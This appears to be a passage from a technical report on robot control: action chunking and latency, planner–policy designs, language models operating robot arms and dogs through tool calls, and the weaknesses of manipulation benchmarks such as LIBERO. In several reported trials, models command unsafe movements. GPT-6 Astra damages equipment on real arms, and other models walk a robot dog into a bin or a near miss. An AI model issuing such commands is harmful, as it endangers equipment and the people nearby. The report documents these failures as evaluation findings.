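Unlike the warehouse arm, which is bolted to the floor, a humanoid that lifts a box of bearings has to shift its hips and legs to avoid tipping over. Developers often train a separate policy for this with reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. They vary the friction, mass and motor strength between simulations, a technique called domain randomisation. Nobody knows a real robot's exact properties, so a policy that copes with these variations is more likely to work on one.

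Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes such a policy for the company's humanoid. The network has only 10 million parameters. It takes in the joint angles and the body's motion and outputs motor commands 1,000 times a second. It learned to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement in over 200,000 parallel simulations, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. In the company's video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not report error rates or how many attempts the video took.

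A walking policy allows the model that commands it to be slow. Kadam and Parsa describe NaVILA, a navigation model that processes about one camera frame per second and outputs movement commands in words. A walking policy trained with reinforcement learning carries out the commands.

### Moving while the model computes

A chunk of 50 actions at 50 hertz covers one second. If the VLA takes δ seconds to compute a chunk and each action lasts Δt seconds, the delay in actions is

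d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and 20 milliseconds per action, d is 5. By the time the chunk is ready, its first five actions are stale because the moments for which the model planned them have passed. A bearing rolling at 20 cm per second has also moved 2 cm.

A delay of this size is typical. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports a total delay of 108 milliseconds for a stationary robot connected to a server, including 97 milliseconds for the model. On a mobile robot, slower networking and image processing raised the total to 139 milliseconds.

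The simplest solution is to stop the arm while the model computes. If the arm carries out 25 actions in half a second and then waits 100 milliseconds, it stands still for a sixth of the time. The pauses also create situations that are missing from the training data, because human operators don't pause this often.

With asynchronous inference, the robot continues with the old chunk of actions while the model computes a new one, but the two chunks may conflict. If the old chunk steers the arm left of a post and the new one steers it right, switching between them makes the arm jerk sideways, and averaging them can send it into the post. When researchers at Physical Intelligence tried averaging with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

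#### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking makes the new chunk continue the old one. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, treat this as a problem of filling in a partly finished picture. Suppose the model starts computing after the arm has carried out 25 of 50 actions, and d is 5. The software divides the new chunk into three parts:

- It fixes the first 5 actions to those of the old chunk, because the arm will carry them out before the new chunk is ready.
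- It guides the next 20 towards the old chunk, with a weight that falls quickly. Halfway through, the weight is only about 0.17, so the model can still respond to a bearing that has moved.
- It leaves the last 25 free, because the old chunk doesn't extend that far.

At each step of flow matching, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old actions and adjusts the direction to reduce the weighted difference. This guidance requires no retraining.

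Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match, over 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. The researchers measured throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time. When the robot stopped between chunks, throughput fell steadily as they added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, but with real-time chunking it did not fall. Without added delay, the advantage of real-time chunking was not statistically significant. Even when the researchers left the pauses out of the count, the robot progressed faster with real-time chunking than when it stopped between chunks, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

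The guidance raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this work into training. The model was given the first few actions of a recorded chunk without noise and learned to predict only the rest. The total delay averaged 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method, and the two performed about equally well at making espresso and building boxes. But the newer version cannot use the old chunk's later actions as a loose guide, and developers have to choose in advance which delays to train for.

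#### How much delay a robot can tolerate

Tests by other researchers are less favourable. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared several methods on LIBERO's simulated tasks with a small VLA. A delay of 20 actions corresponds to 0.4 seconds at 50 hertz:

| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
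| Switching straight to the new chunk | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| Small correcting network | about 70% | about 58% |

The correcting network adjusts every action using the latest image, so it helps with old information as well as jerky movement. Agouzoul's simulated robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, which gave the other methods few chances to use new images. That may explain part of the difference from Physical Intelligence's results. *FutureRTC* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also found jerky movement and slower completion with real-time chunking.

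A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly, a problem *FASTER* (2026) says earlier work neglected. Suppose the VLA starts a new chunk every 0.5 seconds and takes 0.1 seconds to compute it. If the bearing starts to roll just after the camera takes an image, the arm may not respond for 0.6 seconds. At 20 cm per second, the bearing will have rolled 12 cm by then. Starting a chunk every 0.1 seconds would cut the longest wait to 0.2 seconds but require five times as much computation.

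Another option is to compute several chunks and use a newer image to choose among them. *PACT-VLA* (2026) reports that this raised average success on three real tasks to 82%, from 60% when the robot switched straight to each new chunk. This comparison doesn't show how much the method would add to real-time chunking on a real robot.

### Connecting the planner to the motor policy

Kadam and Parsa write a two-level policy, in slightly simplified form, as

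π(Aₜ | oₜ) = π_low(Aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, zₜ) × π_high(zₜ | Iₜ, ℓ)

The planner π_high reads the images Iₜ and the instruction ℓ and outputs zₜ. The motor policy π_low turns zₜ, the images and the joint angles qₜ into a chunk of actions. Developers have to decide what zₜ should be.

#### Subtasks in words

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a short command as zₜ, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters chooses the command, and π0 carries it out. The vision-language model runs again every second, or immediately when a person speaks. If a worker says "not that one", the model can use the camera images to work out which bearing the worker means.

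To train the planner, Shi and colleagues divided robot recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. They used a larger model to generate requests that could have led to each skill. For "pick up KitKat", it might generate "Can you get me something sweet?" The planner learned to predict the skill from the request.

Because the commands are in ordinary language, the firm can log them and have a program block forbidden ones. But words are a poor way to specify exactly how hard to grip or what path to follow.

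#### A continuous signal

Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid in which the planner passes the motor policy a list of numbers instead of words. The planner has 7 billion parameters and updates the list seven to nine times a second. The motor policy has 80 million parameters and outputs 200 actions a second, or 22 to 29 for each planner update. The motor policy also receives its own camera images, so it can react to a moving object before the planner does.

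The developers trained both networks together, giving the planner slightly older images than the motor policy to match the delay on the real robot. The numbers that the planner sends to the motor policy can carry details that would be hard to put into words, but staff cannot read them to find out why the robot reached into the wrong bin. Because the networks learned this signal together, the developers can't replace the planner without further training.

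#### A VLA as a tool

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model controls the whole task and calls the VLA as one of its tools. If a user asks it to pack a suitcase for London, it can look up the weather forecast and then call the VLA to pack a rain jacket. It uses feedback to check whether each step has succeeded before starting the next. At the repair firm, such a model could search the stock database and then call the VLA to pick up the bearing.

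The reasoning model gives its instructions in words, as in Hi Robot, but it can also use digital tools and change its plan between steps. It may misjudge whether a step succeeded. If it mistakes an empty gripper for a full one, for example, it may send an empty box to the lorry.

The VLA can also reason in words before it moves, for example by outputting "move the gripper to the left". In Google DeepMind's tests, this improved progress on tasks with several steps. Generating the extra text takes time, so this reasoning is better suited to pauses between movements than to moments when the robot must react quickly, such as catching a rolling bearing.

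### On the robot or in the cloud

The VLA can run on the robot, on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre. Agouzoul lists estimated delays for π0, based on what the hardware could achieve in theory:

| Where the model runs | Delay | Stale actions at 50 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| Small computer on the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73 ms | 3 |
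| Fast cloud over a wired connection | 23 ms | 1 |
| Slow cloud over 4G | 273 ms | 13 |

Real delays can be much longer. The same estimates give 31 milliseconds for π0 on a desktop graphics card, but Kadam and Parsa report a measured delay of 73 milliseconds.

A fast server can therefore respond sooner than a computer on the robot, even with the network delay. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) found that computing on the robot took up to about three times as long as using a local server over Wi-Fi 7. The paper also cites earlier work in which computing on the robot shortened battery life by up to 45%. Its server, with four graphics cards, handled 64 robots and met its deadlines for 98% of requests. If each robot requests two chunks a second, a 2% failure rate means each robot gets a late chunk about every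 25 seconds. A broken server would affect all 64 robots.

Helix avoids the network by running both models on the robot. Other designs run only the slower work remotely. In *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot can get its chunks from a remote server, but the action queue and body control always stay on the robot. Kadam and Parsa describe AsyncVLA, a navigation system in which a small model on the robot adjusts the output of a large remote model to current conditions. The system tolerates delays of up to six seconds.

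#### When the connection drops

Suppose the warehouse arm loses its connection just as a new chunk is due. If it normally switches after 25 of 50 actions, it has half a second of planned movement left. Finishing those actions would rely on increasingly old images, and a sudden stop could shake the bearing loose. Software on the robot should detect the missing chunk and slow the arm along its planned path. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that slows by 2 metres per second every second stops within 0.25 seconds and about 6 cm.

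The joint controller should then hold the arm still and keep the gripper closed. Cutting power to the motors could let the arm fall unless it has brakes. If the VLA outputs speeds instead of positions, the software must set them to zero, because repeating the last command would keep the arm moving. A humanoid can't safely freeze mid-step, so its balance policy has to run on the robot and bring it to a stable stance.

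Losing only the planner is less urgent. The arm can finish placing the bearing in its box and then wait for the next subtask. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any chunk based on old images and start again with a new one. It should also report the delay to the repair firm's agent, which may need to ask the haulage company for a later collection.

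## General language models as robot operators

Policies trained on robot data controlled the robots in the last two sections. The repair firm's existing agent runs on a general language model, and the firm could also give it the warehouse arm as a tool, alongside the stock search. The model would then request movements through tool calls and receive camera images and joint angles as tool results.

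### Turning a robot into a tool

Many robots run on ROS (Robot Operating System), free software in which separate programs exchange messages. One program might publish camera images while another plans paths for the arm. ROS has "topics" for continuous streams such as images, "services" for single requests and answers, and "actions" for longer jobs that report progress and can be cancelled.

An MCP server can join this network as one more program. It offers the model tools such as `get_image` and `move_gripper`, and turns each call into ROS messages. MCP's Tasks extension suits slow movements because it supports progress reports and cancellation. Developers should choose the tools carefully, because a general tool that publishes any message on any topic lets the model send commands straight to the motors and bypass the path planner's checks.

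A model can also use a robot as a tool without MCP. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), a Google post of 13 October, describes a robot arm controlled through ordinary web requests. One address returns the arm's position and its latest camera image, and another runs commands such as `robot.grasp` and `robot.place`. Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2* describes a planning model that lets engineers register a VLA or a navigation program as a tool. The robot keeps moving while the model plans the next step.

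#### One movement from start to finish

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave language models only two tools for controlling a pair of simulated arms. `move_eef` moves the end effectors, and `give_up` ends the attempt. To reach for a bearing, the model might output this call:

```json
{
  "name": "move_eef",
  "arguments": {
    "targets": {"right_x": 0.32, "right_y": -0.18, "right_z": 0.95, "right_gripper": 1},
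    "note": "The bearing is ahead and to the right. I will stop above it with the gripper open."
  }
}
```

The first three numbers are a position in metres, and a gripper value of 1 means fully open. Each arm has seven such values, including three angles, and any value that the model leaves out stays as it is. Ordinary software with no trained policy then carries out the call:

1. It checks the values against fixed limits. The height, for example, must be between 0.7 and 1.565 metres.
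2. It looks for a path of joint angles that leads to the target. If it finds none, or a value is out of range, the model gets an error message and the arm stays still.
3. It tells the model that it has accepted the target and how long the movement will take, then sends the arm 25 positions a second.
4. After the movement, it sends the model new images from three cameras, the positions of both arms and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, such as 20 mm.

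The model has to estimate the bearing's coordinates from flat images because the interface provides no depth measurements or object positions. The model keeps the text of the whole attempt but only the last two sets of images. The software does not guarantee collision-free movements, so a valid path can still run into something.

Zhang and colleagues left out tools for picking and placing because these would do part of the task for the model. Rao's arm has both tools, and its software also draws a grid of coordinates on the camera image, so the model can read off a position instead of estimating it. Both set-ups have a language model operating a robot arm, but they test quite different skills.

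### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic in July, tested twelve language models on simulated robots and compared four interfaces:

| Interface | What the model produces | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Every motor command or small arm movement | Arm tasks succeeded 0 to 5.5% of the time |
| Written code | A Python program that controls the robot | The best programs balanced a four-legged robot |
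| Training a policy | A reward function, a network and a training schedule | Usually worse than written code on simple tasks |
| Supervising a policy | Instructions or corrections for a pretrained policy | Far better than direct commands |

#### Direct commands

Controlling a legged robot's motors in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Without reasoning, the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model computed its next command. The results for legged robots therefore show what the models might do if they were much faster, and are little evidence of what they could do with a real robot today.

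Even with the pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but could not get it to stand up. No model got a humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor, whether by direct commands, code or training.

The researchers did not pause the simulator for the robot arm, which has a fixed base and cannot fall over. On 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove, Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). Newer models got further before failing. For example, Opus 4.6 reached and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

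Many of the failures seem to come from poor judgement of position. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image, which returned the name and distance of whatever was under it. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Colouring the image by depth made little difference, although the coloured image contained similar information. With the walking robot, a compass reading helped every model, much as the cursor had helped with the gripper.

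More reasoning made the Claude models slower and rarely helped. A turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at high reasoning typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

#### Written code

When a model writes a control program, its speed affects only the writing, because the finished program can run as fast as the robot needs. Programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance.

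On the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, newer models mostly did no better than older ones on the first attempt, but they improved more after seeing how their earlier programs had failed. Failed attempts do little harm in a simulator, but they might break a real robot.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same approach on a harder problem by having GPT-6 Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong and missing notes. After 33 tries at "Twinkle, Twinkle", the program scored 0.902, compared with 0.886 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On a Chopin excerpt, the score was only 0.599 after 150 tries. The researchers also ran the "Twinkle" program unchanged on new music. It scored 0.903 on a C major scale but 0.556 on a D major scale, so a program that works well on one task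 may need more tries on a similar one.

#### Training a policy

A model that trains a policy has to define the reward, choose a network and divide up its limited training time, and a poor choice at any step can spoil the result. On the simple tasks, nearly all models did worse by training a policy than by writing code. In a pinball game invented for the study, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots, with four hours and a graphics processor for each run.

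#### Supervising a policy

For navigation, Berman and colleagues gave the models a pretrained walking policy that takes speed and turn commands, like those from a joystick. Across eleven tasks, such as finding a marked table or getting through a maze, Mythos Preview had the highest combined score, 54 out of 100, while Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The models often lost track of where the robot was. They could learn a short route through an L-shaped corridor from a few practice runs, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a harder course even after twenty.

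Informal trials with a real robot dog went wrong in similar ways. No model completed a lap of the office corridors by sight. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way because it appeared left of a mark in the centre of the image, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the target table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

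For the arm, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did much better this way than with direct commands, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overrode movements that would have worked.

The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Supervision by Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 improved on that result, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on familiar tasks, so they apparently failed to detect its errors. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

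These results suggest that the repair firm should let its VLA pick ordinary bearings unsupervised. The language model would be more useful when a pick has failed or a part is new.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks with a public ranking of robot policies. Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether a general language model can replace such a policy. They ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each task, for 2,100 trials. The model could move the arms only through `move_eef` and received no robot training for the test.

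Astra's average success rate was 22.48%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialist policies on the leaderboard of 10 September 2026. The best specialist policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. Other language models did far worse with the same interface. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded 1.92% of the time over 420 trials. Astra's result is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

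| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%.

Astra's results also vary widely within these groups. It picked up a named object from among several in 84% of trials, while none of the four best specialist policies exceeded 28%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. It built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy. In a mahjong task, Astra could select the correct tile but never completed the task in 50 trials, while one specialist succeeded in 90%. A model like this might find an unusual part in the warehouse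 from its description and lift it out of the bin, but it would be a poor choice for fitting a bearing onto a shaft.

The comparison was not entirely equal. The language models got a text describing each task and how RoboDojo scores its stages, while the specialist policies did not. But the interface may have held Astra back, because `move_eef` is badly suited to fast movements or continuous contact, and the lack of depth measurements makes precise work harder. Zhang and colleagues also tested each model with only one random seed and in only one simulator.

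#### Examples and corrections

People often learn a manual task by watching someone do it, and language models often improve when given an example. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works for Astra by showing it a successful attempt at the same task with the objects in different places. They compared 340 matched trials:

| Example | Success rate | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
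|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | | |
| Camera images and arm positions | 17.9% | 31 | 48 |
| Description in words | 12.9% | 18 | 52 |

The decline with images is small enough that chance could explain it, but the decline with text is much harder to attribute to chance. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. It may also have understood most tasks already, in which case an example would not help it move more precisely. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it tested only one example at a time.

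Astra could sometimes correct itself during an attempt. The researchers took eight picking tasks that it had solved and interfered with its cameras or movements. It still succeeded in all eight with the images upside down and in six with them mirrored. It succeeded in three when every movement was shifted by about 10 cm in a random direction, and in four when the coordinate axes were reversed. In one of those four, Astra noted after five calls that it had confused forwards and backwards, then picked up the scissors. The tool description listed the reversed limits, which may have given it a hint.

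#### Tests on real robots

The researchers also began tests on real arms but stopped because Astra repeatedly requested unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks. One trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a complete success. These trials are a selected sample, so 1 in 33 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's success rate on hardware. The damage is still strong evidence that checking whether a target is within reach does not make a movement safe.

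### Connecting to unfamiliar hardware

Before an agent can move a robot, someone has to connect the agent's computer to the robot's software. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model helps with this. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience formed two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball.

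The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team gave up on the easiest method after reading misleading advice online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Each condition had only one team, so differences between the people could explain part of the result.

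The team with Claude also caused a near miss. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The command was valid, and a limit on speed alone would not have blocked it.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361.

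This is a very large gain, but the tasks were mainly software work, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

#### Flying a drone

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* covers a harder task, in which a model must program a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs built the test, divided it into five parts and ran most of it in simulation. For each part, the model had to match software that the company's staff had written with help from coding agents.

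Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. In its best runs it matched or beat this baseline at locating the drone, navigating, detecting the person and following them. It was weak at turning video of the office into a 3D map, where it reached about 47% of the baseline. In a test with the real drone, errors in the map caused errors in navigation, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had marked as a doorway. Fable 5 therefore failed the whole task, even though it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did.

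The best runs also make the models look more dependable than they are. Averaged over ten runs, Fable 5 matched the baseline on only three of the five parts. Anthropic estimates that the models' average results lag about six months behind their best ones. The tests used slow drones in one office with few people, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform in crowded or outdoor places.

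### Why some studies report much higher success

Published results for language models operating robots range from almost complete failure to near-human reliability. Part of this range comes from differences between models, such as the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, and part comes from the choice of tasks. Astra scored 84% on picking up named objects in RoboDojo but zero on inserting tubes.

The functions a model can call matter just as much. *CaP-X* (2026) tests how well models control robots by writing programs when they are given different sets of ready-made functions. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, models that had commands such as "grasp object X and lift it" only needed to put them in the right order. When the models had to combine image processing, grasp planning and joint calculations themselves, success rates fell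 sharply. In a single attempt, none of the twelve models matched programs written by people.

The team then built a system called CaP-Agent0 around the models, without training them further. It writes nine candidate programs at once and merges them, saves useful functions from successful runs, and has a separate model describe in words what changed after each step. With only the basic functions, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. The Decoder also reports that CaP-Agent0 was about as good as the VLA π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks when objects had moved, and clearly better when the instructions were reworded.

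| Study | Model | Tasks | Help from the tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | 40 kitchen tasks | Images and force readings | 5.5% |
| The same, with the cursor | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 of these tasks | Name and distance of objects | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 42 tabletop tasks | Path planning | 22.5% |
| *CaP-X* (CaP-Agent0) | One to three models | 7 arm tasks | Image processing and grasp planning | As good as human code on 4 tasks |

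Ready-made functions can also limit a robot's performance. *MobiAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaP-X on a mobile robot. CaP-X reached a radio in all ten attempts but grasped it in only two, while MobiAgent grasped it in nine. CaP-X relied on a separate trained network to plan its grasps, so a better language model might not have helped much.

A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, and some tests give the model these positions. The model then still has to plan a movement, but it doesn't have to find the bearing in an image. A warehouse camera doesn't supply exact positions, so a success rate obtained with them can be far too optimistic for a real arm. Zhang and colleagues withheld object positions, so their 22.5% comes from a harder test than a higher figure obtained with positions supplied.

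Some studies, including *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* by Jia and colleagues, found strong results for Astra on real robots. Zhang and colleagues point out that these studies used different interfaces and small sets of tasks chosen by their authors. The studies show that a language model can control a real arm, but not how it would compare with specialist policies on a broad set of tasks.

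### Robot intelligence from the cloud

Most robots run a model adapted to their own type, so improving each type takes engineers considerable work. Isola argues that general models could change this, because a model in the cloud is not tied to one kind of robot and companies have already built the data centres to run it. A manufacturer would only need to release an update that gives the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. After that, every improvement to the model would reach all connected robots at once, without new hardware.

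Isola's claim is about how fast robot intelligence spreads, and he accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. Project Fetch supports the claim, since Opus 4.7 connected to an unfamiliar robot within minutes. A small firm that can't afford a robotics team might set up a robot arm in an afternoon. But connected robots share the model's faults as well as its improvements, so an update that makes the model worse at judging distances would make every connected arm worse on the same day, even if the firm changed nothing.

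The most obvious objection is the delay between commands. Astra's successful picks in the interference tests took about 15 calls each. At an assumed ten seconds per call, one pick would take two and a half minutes. That could be acceptable for a few unusual parts a day but not for a busy packing line. Faster models would help, but the network delay would remain unless code or a policy on the robot handled the fast steps.

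Reliability may be harder to fix. Errors add up over several movements as they do over digital steps, but a failed movement may also damage the part or the arm. Language models have improved quickly, but the Astra trials suggest that a model can understand a task long before it can carry it out safely.

Google's work with Gemini 4 Argon shows several uses for a general model besides moving the robot. In one of Rao's demonstrations, Argon has Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, throw away drink cans. Before Spot steps on the real pedal of the bin, Argon builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises balancing on three legs. In another, Argon uses the grasping and placing functions to stand a mug upright and put a napkin in it. The videos show that Argon can do these tasks, but not how often it fails. Argon also scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, which Google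 says is the highest score of any leading model. Astra's results on the mahjong task show that a correct answer about where an object is does not guarantee a successful grasp.

Google still uses a specialized model for regular work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a new VLA on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Argon supervises the robot's decisions, and that during development it generated thousands of simulations from a real scene and helped find out why tasks failed. Most of this work is not urgent, so Argon's speed matters much less than it would in direct control.

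A robot can still depend on the cloud when a specialist model controls its movement. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the new system also runs on remote servers, which adds delay. Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a robot that can do many different tasks. For the repair firm, accuracy matters more if its arm picks the same 400 parts every day. If every job brings an unfamiliar part, a slower general model might be the only one that can find it.

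## How reliably robots complete physical tasks

Before the repair firm lets its arm pack bearings unattended, it needs to know how often the arm will fail. Published success rates can be badly misleading. The VLA π0.5 succeeds in about 97% of attempts on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark researchers in this field report most often, but in only about 13% at 18 tasks with real robots.

### What a LIBERO score measures

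The usual LIBERO test has four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. According to *PAIR* (2026), the suites vary the spatial relationships, the objects, the goals and the task length. A policy learns from 50 human demonstrations of each task and then gets 50 attempts at each. The model in *ThinkWAM* (2026) succeeded in 1,974 of the 2,000 attempts.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test keeps the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as the training and shifts only the starting positions slightly. A policy can therefore score well by repeating the movement it learned for each task.

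Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small model to find out how little ability a high score requires. The model had 90 million parameters and no earlier robot training. It could not read instructions, so it looked up a learned code for each task. It scored 99.0% on the spatial suite, 100% on objects, 98.8% on goals and 92.4% on long tasks, where the best published result was 98.8%. A VLA with a similar score may have much wider abilities, but the score is not evidence of them.

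Small differences between the top models' scores also mean little. Jiang and colleagues checked claims to have beaten the previous best result on LIBERO, and the published scores were enough to prove that the improvement was statistically significant for only 19.8% of them.

### Moving the camera and the objects

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of the test: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants, each of which a policy attempts once after training only on the standard demonstrations. The table shows success rates for four models under five of the changes:

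| Model | Standard test | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |

A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the main camera moved. In the warehouse, a worker who bumps the camera bracket could cause a working arm to fail.

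Newer models lose less performance when the test is varied. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 fell from 96.8% on the standard test to 80.0% across all the variants. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, and *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 88.2% for one model. But progress is uneven. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* drops by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moves.

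LIBERO-PRO is harder. Its position test swaps the positions of the target and another object, and its task test requires a new task. The model in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93% of the time with reworded instructions and 72% with altered objects, but only 18% with changed positions and 21% with changed tasks. An overall average hides these differences. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that OpenVLA averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO without solving any of the position or task tests.

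Results for the same model also depend on who runs the test. On the public ranking, π0.5 averages 11% over the position and task tests. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 31.7% for position and 29.6% for task, leaving out the long suite. Singh and Kanjilal attribute part of the difference to the instruction the policy receives. In a separate evaluation that took the instructions from the altered task files, π0.5 scored 26% on the task tests, compared with 1% on the ranking.

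Rankings on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, can reverse when conditions change. In August 2026, FastWAM ranked first in clean scenes with 77.8% but scored only 1.9% in randomised ones, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). π0.5 ranked third in clean scenes with 70.7% and scored 46.0% in randomised ones.

### Did the models memorise the scenes?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorised movements and layouts. In one test, they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, and the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

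The models do not seem to have memorised the exact starting positions in the test. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions by the same rules and gave each of three models 10,000 attempts, success rates changed by less than a percentage point. They also caution that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO use conditions outside the training data, so a lower score on them may show only that a model generalises poorly.

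Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, then looked at where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to where the original task's object stood, so they were following the scene rather than the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, so they did use the instruction, but mainly to recall a location.

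π0.5 could often see the object as well. When the researchers moved an object, the part of the network that processes its name drew on the correct area of the image. They then blocked connections inside the network to find out whether this information affected the arm. In π0.5, the instruction can influence an action directly or through the image features:

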